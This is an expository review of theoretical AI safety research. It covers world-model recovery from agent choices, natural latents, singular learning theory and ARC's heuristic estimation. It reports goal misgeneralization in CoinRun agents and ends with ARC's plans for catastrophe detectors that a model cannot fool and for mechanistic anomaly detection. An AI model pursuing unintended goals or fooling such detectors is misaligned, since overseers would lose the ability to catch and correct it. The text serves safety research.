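The observer can get more equations from other interventions. Suppose the observer knows that B's cure rate is 0.5 and tells the agent that, with probability $q$, the hidden variable is 1, and that otherwise A is certain to fail. If A cures a share $p$ of patients when the variable is 1, its overall chance of a cure is $pq$. The agent switches treatments at $q = 0.625$, where A and B are equally likely to work, so $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. A similar experiment with the variable at 0, in which A is otherwise certain to succeed, gives a cure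 rate of 0.2. The two rates differ, so the observer has learned from the agent's choices that the hidden variable affects whether A works, and by how much.

### The causal theorem

A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. It predicts the result of an intervention, which replaces one variable's usual mechanism and leaves the others alone. Correlations can't predict this. Smoke and fire are correlated, but, as Levine notes, a smoke machine doesn't start fires. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received treatment. If the treatment lowers fever without curing the infection, a doctor who knows only that fever and infection are correlated will send sick people home.

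Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision and whose utility function the researchers know. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for instance by fixing, shifting or flipping it, or else hides one of the agent's observations. The agent knows which intervention, or random mixture of interventions, is in force, but it can't retrain. Suppose that its regret is at most $\delta$ in every case. Then, for almost all such tasks, its choices determine a causal model in which every probability satisfies

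$$\big|P'(v \mid \text{causes of } v) - P(v \mid \text{causes of } v)\big| \le \gamma(\delta).$$

Here $P$ is the true probability, $P'$ is the recovered one, and $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. An agent with no regret reveals the exact graph and probabilities for everything that influences its utility. If the agent has some regret, the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. In the treatment example, an agent allowed a regret of 0.03 could switch anywhere between $q = 0.59$ and $q = 0.66$, so the estimate of $p$ could be from 0.75 to 0.85.

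The words "almost all" exclude coincidences. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of an outcome, not its average, may have no effect on expected utility and therefore none on the agent's choices. A more serious restriction is that the decision must not change the environment variables that utility depends on. Diagnosis usually meets this condition, but flying a drone doesn't, because each move changes the situation the drone faces next. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without the restriction, and a later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the conclusion to decisions that do change these variables.

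Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a low-regret policy for any utility function over the same variables. Causal knowledge is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness. But this robustness is demanding, because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable. An agent that only has to cope with interventions on some of them presumably needs less causal knowledge.

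### Agents that pursue long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then start the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

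Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. Researchers give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: in 100 pushes, the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The agent can't influence the count, so an optimal agent chooses the likelier option, which is "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and "at most $r$" once $r$ reaches about 70. Its actions show which option it is pursuing, so the researchers can vary $r$, see where the agent switches, and learn the door's probability to within about 0.01 without pushing the door themselves.

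For agents that fall short of the optimum, the theorem guarantees that

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another and $\hat P$ is the estimate. Take an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, so that $\delta = 0.9$. With $n = 101$, the researchers can find the door's probability to within 0.2, and with $n = 10{,}001$ to within 0.02. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

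The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. Even for an optimal agent, the permitted error at $n = 101$ for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet this standard without representing rare accidents at all, though these may be what a safety engineer most wants to ask about.

The argument also fails for agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind gives no useful information about the probabilities. Roughly, it has to identify the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to represent how likely that action is to work.

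They tested the method on agents trained on random experience in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, because real agents will also fail at some goals. But the simulated world has only $20\times5\times20 = 2{,}000$ probabilities, and a world with a million states and five actions would have five trillion.

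Several other problems must be solved before these theorems could become a practical tool. The causal theorem assumes that researchers can query the agent's policy exactly and without limit. If they see only sampled actions, they need to know how many samples are enough, and Levine lists this as an open problem. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, whereas *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) studies decisions under uncertainty.

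An agent can also "contain" a model in the 2025 theorem's sense without any part of the agent looking like one. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out how it stores its knowledge. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board among the network's internal values, and when they edited it, the predictions changed to match the new board.

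### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive the world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three, but someone watching an unfamiliar agent has only its policy, which is the situation Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 impossibility result applies to.

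The treatment example shows the difficulty. Suppose a second agent wants patients to stay ill and has its facts backwards. It believes that A cures 20% of patients when the hidden variable is 1 and 80% when it is 0. It therefore expects A to cure a share $0.8-0.6\,\alpha$ of patients, and prescribes A when this is below B's 0.5, that is, when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. The first agent, which wants cures and has its facts right, makes the same choices. Correcting the second agent's beliefs would make it choose the worse treatment.

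Further experiments can distinguish the two agents only if the observer knows how they understand the experiments. An agent told that A is certain to work might get that backwards too. Preferring the simpler explanation, as Kosoy proposes, doesn't obviously help either, because these two are about equally simple. Knowing how the agent learned would help more, since an agent trained on accurate hospital records is unlikely to have reversed the cure rates. But that requires an extra assumption about its training, which its choices alone don't support.

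### Natural latents

Even if researchers know the goal and recover a world model, they still have to decide which variables to write it in. Richens and colleagues assume that researchers already have a list of states, but a machine might divide up the world quite differently. Two models can also make identical predictions using different latent variables, which are quantities that help explain observations but can't be observed directly, such as the bias of a coin.

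Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given $\Lambda$, the observations are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. Everything that one observation reveals about the other goes through $\Lambda$.
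- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In the approximate version, the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ must be small. This is the average surprise that remains about $\Lambda$ after seeing $X_i$, measured in bits, and one toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the rest. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either half can be used to estimate a bias $b$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{b(1-b)/500}$, which is at most about 0.022, so redundancy holds approximately. It can't hold exactly, because no finite number of flips determines every decimal place of the bias. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one half, but mediation then holds only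 approximately. For someone who knows only that the bias is about 0.6, the first half still gives some evidence of whether it is nearer 0.58 or 0.62, which helps predict the second half. More flips allow finer rounding but don't remove this trade-off.

The translation theorem assumes that each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. The proof in the exact case is short.

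1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Then $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are always equal.
2. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So once Bob's latent is fixed, Alice's is fixed as well.
4. For the converse, Bob is free to use $X_1$ itself as his latent, or $X_2$ itself, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must be a function of both, which is redundancy.

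If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ are the errors in mediation and redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the more common side in the other, because the batches rarely disagree unless the coin is nearly fair. Bob, whose latent is the exact bias, can therefore recover Carol's cruder concept, "favours heads", to within about 0.12 bits.

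Their physical example is a gas at a steady temperature. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion, and given the temperature, the details of distant portions are nearly independent. Diamond may be natural in a similar way, since we can learn the shared crystal structure from any chip. If so, a machine that makes the same predictions about the chips as we do, and whose latents explain what the chips have in common, must hold the information needed to pick out diamond, even if it models the world in terms of protons and electrons. Somebody would still have to find the translation between its terms and ours, because the theorem doesn't supply it.

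### Condensation

A natural latent captures what a whole set of observations has in common, but most concepts concern only some of them. Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows many latents, each attached to the observations it helps to explain. As *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains, the theory scores a model on every group of observations by adding up the entropy of the latents needed to reconstruct that group. It measures each latent's entropy given the broader latents above it, to avoid counting shared information twice. This total can't be less than the entropy of the group, and a model that reaches this minimum for every group is a perfect condensation.

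Suppose the data are points in four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two pairs. A model that packs everything into one long list of numbers works well for questions about all the points but badly for questions about one point, because answering even those requires the whole list. A better model has one latent for the shared shape, one for the position of each pair and one for the centre of each cluster.

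If two models are both perfect condensations of the same observations, each concept in one model, together with the broader concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. In imperfect models, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and the guarantee is weaker.

### Where translation may fail

The translation theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small disagreements between Alice's and Bob's predictions. A reply in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges this but adds that another version of the theory, based on program length, avoids the problem. The weakness matters for advanced AI because a machine much more capable than people will often predict better than they do. Translation should be safest where the machine's advantage is small.

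People also care about things that ordinary observations don't settle, such as whether a smiling patient is content, and these concepts may fail the redundancy condition. Hoping to make their conditions easier to meet, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent satisfies a looser, probabilistic version, some latent approximately satisfies the strict version. The proof had a fatal flaw, and the question is still open. According to another reply in the discussion, anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

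Wentworth and Lorell have some empirical grounds for optimism. Children learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have most of the concept, and separately trained neural networks seem to learn similar internal representations. However, those networks mostly learned from text and pictures that people made, so their agreement is weaker evidence about a machine that learns mainly from its own experiments.

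## Singular learning theory: which solution training finds

The theorems about world models start from an agent that is already competent. Singular learning theory studies an earlier step, when training arrives at one network out of the many that would fit the same data. Large networks reach zero training error even when researchers replace the correct labels with random ones, and Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can match any labels on $n$ data points of $d$ numbers each. A perfect score on the training data is therefore weak evidence of how a network will handle new inputs.

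### The coin game

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe the video-game agent that learned to move right instead of reaching the coin. They trained it on CoinRun, which has randomly generated levels and rewards only reaching the coin. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where an agent in a new situation keeps its capabilities but pursues an unintended goal. This can be worse than incompetence because the agent applies its skill to the wrong goal.

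The coin had little influence on the agent. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps, but it is hard to guess how much variation an agent needs. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah and colleagues report in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese lay near the top right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an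 agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, a preference for colour over shape that no theory at the time could have predicted.

### Why neural networks are singular

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, could turn an input $x$ into the output $abx$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ would then change both weights but leave every output the same. If $a$ is 0, the output is 0 whatever $b$ is.

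Most of classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which this can't happen. Different parameters of a regular model always give different predictions, and around the best parameters the loss rises quadratically in every direction, like the sides of a bowl. A model that breaks either condition is singular. Realistic neural networks are singular because their parameters have many freedoms like the one in $a$ and $b$. For example, if a layer gives zero weight to a neuron's output, the weights feeding that neuron can take any value without changing the predictions. The best parameters then form curves or surfaces, which may cross, instead of a single point.

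### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's theory measures how much room there is around the best parameters. Let $K(w)$ be the excess loss, the amount by which a model with parameters $w$ predicts worse on average than the true distribution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of all parameters with $K(w)\le\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1},$$

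where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. A small $\lambda$ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. When $m=1$, halving the permitted error divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the parameters that precisely.

For the loss $K(w)=w^2$ with a single weight between −1 and 1, the excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. In a regular model, each parameter contributes one half in this way, so a model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda=d/2$.

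Now suppose that the right output of the tiny network is always 0. Its excess loss is then proportional to $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$. The nearly optimal weights form a cross around the two axes, with arms that get thinner away from the centre. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross for $K=a^2b^2$ is

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\Big).$$

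The exponent is still 1/2 even though there are two weights, and the logarithm gives $m=2$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the cross of nearly optimal weights takes up 5.6% of the square, compared with 0.008% for the bowl-shaped loss $a^2+b^2$.

### Watanabe's formula

The coefficient matters because it determines how a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. Such a learner starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over parameters, and revises it by Bayes's rule, using the probability $p(X_i\mid w)$ that each parameter gave to each example $X_i$. The revised distribution is called the posterior. The free energy is the learner's total surprise at $n$ examples, if it averages its predictions over the prior:

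$$F_n=-\log\int\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(X_i\mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Watanabe proved that, as $n$ grows,

$$F_n=nS_n+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

Here $S_n$ is the average surprise per example for someone who knows the true distribution, so no learner can do better than the first term on average. The next two terms together penalize complexity, and $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that does not keep growing with $n$. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, that its loss is a sufficiently smooth function, and that random variation in the loss is not too large near the best parameters.

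With a million examples, $\log n$ is 13.8 and $\log\log n$ is 2.6, which gives these penalties:

| Excess loss | Parameters | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 6.9 |
| $a^2+b^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 |

The singular model with two weights has lower free energy than the regular model with one. Free energy is minus the logarithm of a probability, so the gap of 9.5 between the last two rows means that, ignoring the remainder, the data are about 14,000 times more probable under the singular model. It should also predict new data better, because a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about $\lambda/n$.

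The formula also applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, if the first term uses that solution's own loss. A Bayesian learner therefore trades off loss against the coefficient. Suppose solution A has a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a coefficient of 20 but a loss 0.001 lower per example. The posterior favours A until there are about 117,000 examples and B after that, because the advantage in loss grows in proportion to $n$ and the penalty grows only like $\log n$. If both have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the smaller coefficient, and more data of the same kind strengthens that preference.

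This would explain why, in the coin game, adding more levels with the coin on the right does not teach the agent to reach the coin, while adding a few with the coin elsewhere does. "Reach the coin" has a lower loss than "move right" only on levels where the coin is elsewhere. But Watanabe's theorem does not cover learning from rewards or gradient descent, and the agent was trained using both.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

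Algebraic geometers can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for small models, but nobody knows how to do this for most large networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) estimates $\lambda$ by sampling. The local learning coefficient is the value of $\lambda$ near the parameters $w^*$ that training reached.

1. Start at $w^*$ and take small steps that lower the loss, as in ordinary training.
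2. At each step, add random noise to the weights and a gentle pull back towards $w^*$.
3. Average the loss over the places visited, and compare it with the loss at $w^*$.

The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss restrains the noise. For the loss $w^2$, and ignoring the pull, the sampler visits each $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta w^2}$. The average of $w^2$ is then $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, as it should be. A direction in which the loss rises like $w^4$ contributes 1/4, and a perfectly flat direction contributes nothing.

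Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear function in between. These are among the few networks whose exact coefficients are known, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The researchers then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with various settings. Larger steps, smaller batches of data and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though the training loss mostly fell to zero whatever the settings.

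The sampler needs many passes through the data, and the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a measure of local volume that takes less compute and also works away from minima.

### Stages of training

Developmental interpretability tracks the coefficient during training to find when new structure forms inside a network. The research organisation Timaeus does much of this work. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into five stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour.

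- Up to step 900, the model learned which word fragment tends to follow which.
- By step 6,500, it had learned common longer sequences and had begun to use the position of each fragment.
- Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, over two stages, it formed an induction circuit. This mechanism finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again.
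- In the fifth stage, they found no significant change.

Runs from other random starting points gave similar divisions. The method is useful because it needs no advance knowledge of what the model will learn, but it only shows when to look, and people still have to find out what changed. The coefficient fell during the first of the two induction stages, whereas a Bayesian learner typically moves to a higher coefficient in return for a lower loss. There is no full theory of the stages in which the coefficient falls.

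### Billion-parameter language models

Recent tests use Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved throughout training. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked the estimates against something easier to measure. They rounded a model's weights to fewer and fewer permitted values until its loss had risen by 0.5. In theory, a model with a larger coefficient has less room around its solution, so it needs more permitted values. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2=0.98$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit covers a large part of training but leaves out some saved copies. The estimates therefore measure a real property of large models, although they depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

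It is less clear whether they pick out the parts of a model that do a particular job. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how a Pythia model with a billion parameters predicts closing brackets. By disabling parts of the model, they traced the skill to 26 of its 144 components. When they erased the information about which brackets were still open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing random information of the same size made almost no difference.

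They then compared this map with the geometry. At the end of training, removing the components with the highest estimated coefficients tended to have the largest effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. They also tracked a simpler measure, the total curvature of the loss, across 154 saved copies of the model. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its own importance (0.51) barely more than with changes in the importance of a typical component (0.50), so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model.

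Two further findings are a bigger problem for the theory. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size, which changed the model's predictions, so it was not measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network. When Ji and colleagues stayed close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the correction for subtler shapes was typically about 0.03%. The estimate also kept growing, instead of settling, as they made the measurement more sensitive. They tested only one model on one artificial task, but anyone who uses these estimates on large models now has to show that they provide information that curvature does not.

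The susceptibility, a newer tool from the same theory, measures how part of a network responds to a small change in the mix of training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities from a model with 14 million parameters to sort word fragments into 510 clusters. The clusters still held together when the measurements came from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that they reflect patterns in the text.

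### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The main gap in the theory is that it describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameters at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Levine says a central open question is whether Watanabe's theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Some evidence suggests that it does. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study of small autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, in which Bayesian learning and gradient descent both jumped between ways of encoding the data. The estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the same moments. The ResNet18 results are also consistent with this, since larger steps and smaller batches make training noisier, and noisy training is more like sampling. Levine also mentions a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update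 rule.

Deep linear networks show how the two can differ. Suppose that a network with two tables of weights has to learn several independent patterns of different strengths. For suitable starting weights, the amount $a$ that it has learned of a pattern with strength $s$ follows the equation

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Learning is slow while $a$ is near zero, then speeds up, then levels off at $s$. If one pattern has strength 2, another has strength 1 and both start at 0.001, the network has learned half of the stronger one at time $1.9\tau$ and half of the weaker one at $3.5\tau$. The training error therefore falls like a staircase, with a flat stretch before each drop. But if the weaker pattern starts at 0.1, the network has learned half of it by $1.1\tau$, before the stronger one. Gradient descent can thus learn things in a different order merely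 because it started elsewhere, whereas a Bayesian posterior has no starting point.

Both orders lead to the same final solution here, so the theory might still predict where gradient descent ends up. Levine proposes using the staircase to test whether the coefficient steps up as the loss steps down, as it would for a Bayesian learner that accepts more complexity as evidence accumulates. But on each flat stretch the network is near a saddle point, where the loss can still fall in some directions, and nobody has settled how to define the coefficient there.

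Some researchers avoid the gap. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of a trained network as a small Bayesian model, regardless of how training reached it. This is a legitimate way to describe the solution, but it does not explain why training found that one. The sampling is not well understood either. At the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* in late 2025, Ronan Hitchcock said it was surprising in several respects that these samplers can measure local geometry in very large networks.

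### Simple solutions and safe ones

Even a proof that gradient descent favours small learning coefficients would not show that it favours safe solutions. "Move right" is probably a simpler rule than "reach the coin", in which case a preference for simplicity would make the problem worse. Hoogland and colleagues found that a network can become less robust as it becomes simpler. They trained a second network, with about 50,000 parameters, to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its learning coefficient fell substantially and it kept improving on typical inputs, but it got worse on unusually large ones.

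A small coefficient might still make a network easier to understand. In the small networks that use sines and cosines to add numbers on a clock face, each neuron handles a single frequency. Levine asks whether every perfect solution with the smallest possible coefficient has this form. The first interesting case is a clock with five hours and a network with nine hidden neurons, which is small enough for computer algebra. A perfect solution with an equally small coefficient but a different form would show that a small coefficient doesn't guarantee the mechanism that people can understand.

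If developers can influence which solution training finds, they may not need simple solutions to be good ones. *Patterning* (2026) chooses training data to do this. Its test case is a network that can learn to recognise balanced parentheses with either of two algorithms that fit the data equally well. The method selects which one the network learns by using data to target the algorithms' coefficients. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. This approach requires developers to know which solution they want and how it differs from the others, as they did for the parentheses.

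Nobody can yet predict the outcome for the coin game, even in a one-dimensional version. Levine asks how likely a two-layer network is to follow "move right" if the coin's position is random in a given fraction of training episodes. For policies that are linear in their input, a theorem gives the answer, which depends on how the game's state is represented to the agent and not on the random starting weights. For networks of finite width, the question is open, even with two neurons and a coin that never moves in training.

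## Heuristic arguments: estimating behaviour without full proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's non-profit, wants to use a trained network's weights to calculate how often it will do something rare and catastrophic. If a model does so once in a billion conversations, a developer who samples a million of them has a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen. A proof could rule the event out in advance, but ARC expects full proofs to be impractical for large networks. It instead uses heuristic arguments, which are structured estimates that assume quantities are independent until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise.

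### Proofs about small networks

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of some very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had a single layer and one task, to output the largest of several numbers.

Suppose such a network reads four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof runs it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but for ten numbers it would take about $10^{18}$ runs. To write a shorter proof, researchers have to know how the network works. It might give most of its attention to the largest number and copy that number to the output. A proof could then check the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers. But it must use the worst case for whatever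 it leaves unchecked, so it guarantees less accuracy than the network has.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that reads the weights and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A poor explanation makes the bound weak but can't make it false.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network shortens the proofs, and that a tighter bound indicates a more faithful explanation. However, they couldn't shorten the part about copying by much, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

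The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each adding or subtracting 0.1 with no pattern in the signs. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total error of 10. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about 1. Larger networks have far more leftover terms, so a worst-case bound soon becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, which is the starting point of ARC's work.

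### The presumption of independence

Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are three fair random bits. The statement "$x$ and $y$ are both 1" is true a quarter of the time, and so is "$x$ and $z$ are both 1". Someone who knows only these two facts would presume that the statements are independent and estimate that both hold with probability $\tfrac14\times\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$. Noticing that $x$ appears in both statements raises the estimate to $\tfrac18$, because both hold exactly when all three bits are 1. If $z$ then turned out to be always the opposite of $y$, the estimate would fall to 0.

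*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) asks whether an algorithm could reason like this in general. Such an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, takes a quantity $Y$ and a list of arguments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$, and returns an estimate $\mathbb G(Y\mid\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m)$. In the example, $\mathbb G(Y)=\tfrac1{16}$ and $\mathbb G(Y\mid\text{shared }x)=\tfrac18$. Unlike a proven theorem, an estimate can be overturned by a new argument.

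Such an estimator must not generalize from examples as sampling does. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the ARC researcher Michael Winer, illustrates this with whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. The task is to estimate the difference between the share with an even number of prime factors and the share with an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with an even number of prime factors and 480 with an odd number. Sampling gives a difference of 0.04. A heuristic estimator that treats the other numbers as evenly split, and independent of those we checked, gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. This presumption works well here, because number theorists have proved that the difference shrinks towards zero as the range grows.

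The same caution can be a drawback. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. The heuristic estimator updates its estimate only for those 100 inputs, and its estimate for the rest stays the same until researchers supply an argument about how the network works. Researchers who use it therefore depend on finding good arguments.

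### Conditions that are hard to meet together

Christiano and colleagues propose coherence conditions that an adequate estimator should satisfy. One natural condition is linearity, which means the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Another is respect for proofs, so an estimator given a proof that $Y\ge0$ never returns a negative estimate for $Y$.

Three signs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equal to 1 or −1, show how these conditions can clash. Suppose three separate arguments suggest that each pair of signs disagrees 80% of the time, so that each of the products $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$ averages −0.6. By linearity, the estimate of

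$$(a+b+c)^2=3+2(ab+ac+bc)$$

is $3-3.6=-0.6$. But a square can't be negative. The estimator must therefore revise at least one of the three numbers, and nothing in the arguments indicates which. In this case it could move all three equally, to −1/3. A real network would produce a huge number of such constraints without the symmetry that suggests this answer.

The estimator also has to resist misleading selections of true arguments. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 1,000 corrections, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The true total is 0, but anyone who reports only the positive corrections pushes the estimate up to 5, even though every argument they give is correct. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. They show that one simple candidate is inadequate.

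### Rare failures and wrong reasons

One of the two uses that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has in mind for such estimates is low-probability estimation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple safety plan. Developers build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, then train the model to minimise the probability of a catastrophic output. They also search for kinds of input that make such outputs more likely, and train on those. The plan requires a detector that the model can't fool and a way to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling.

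Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If researchers can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities roughly, while finding a single catastrophe by chance would take about $10^{18}$ samples. An undiscovered link between the conditions would make the product far too low, as the shared bit did in the earlier example.

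The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that seem good for the wrong reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. If researchers had an explanation of the normal predictions, they could check whether it also accounts for a new prediction, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

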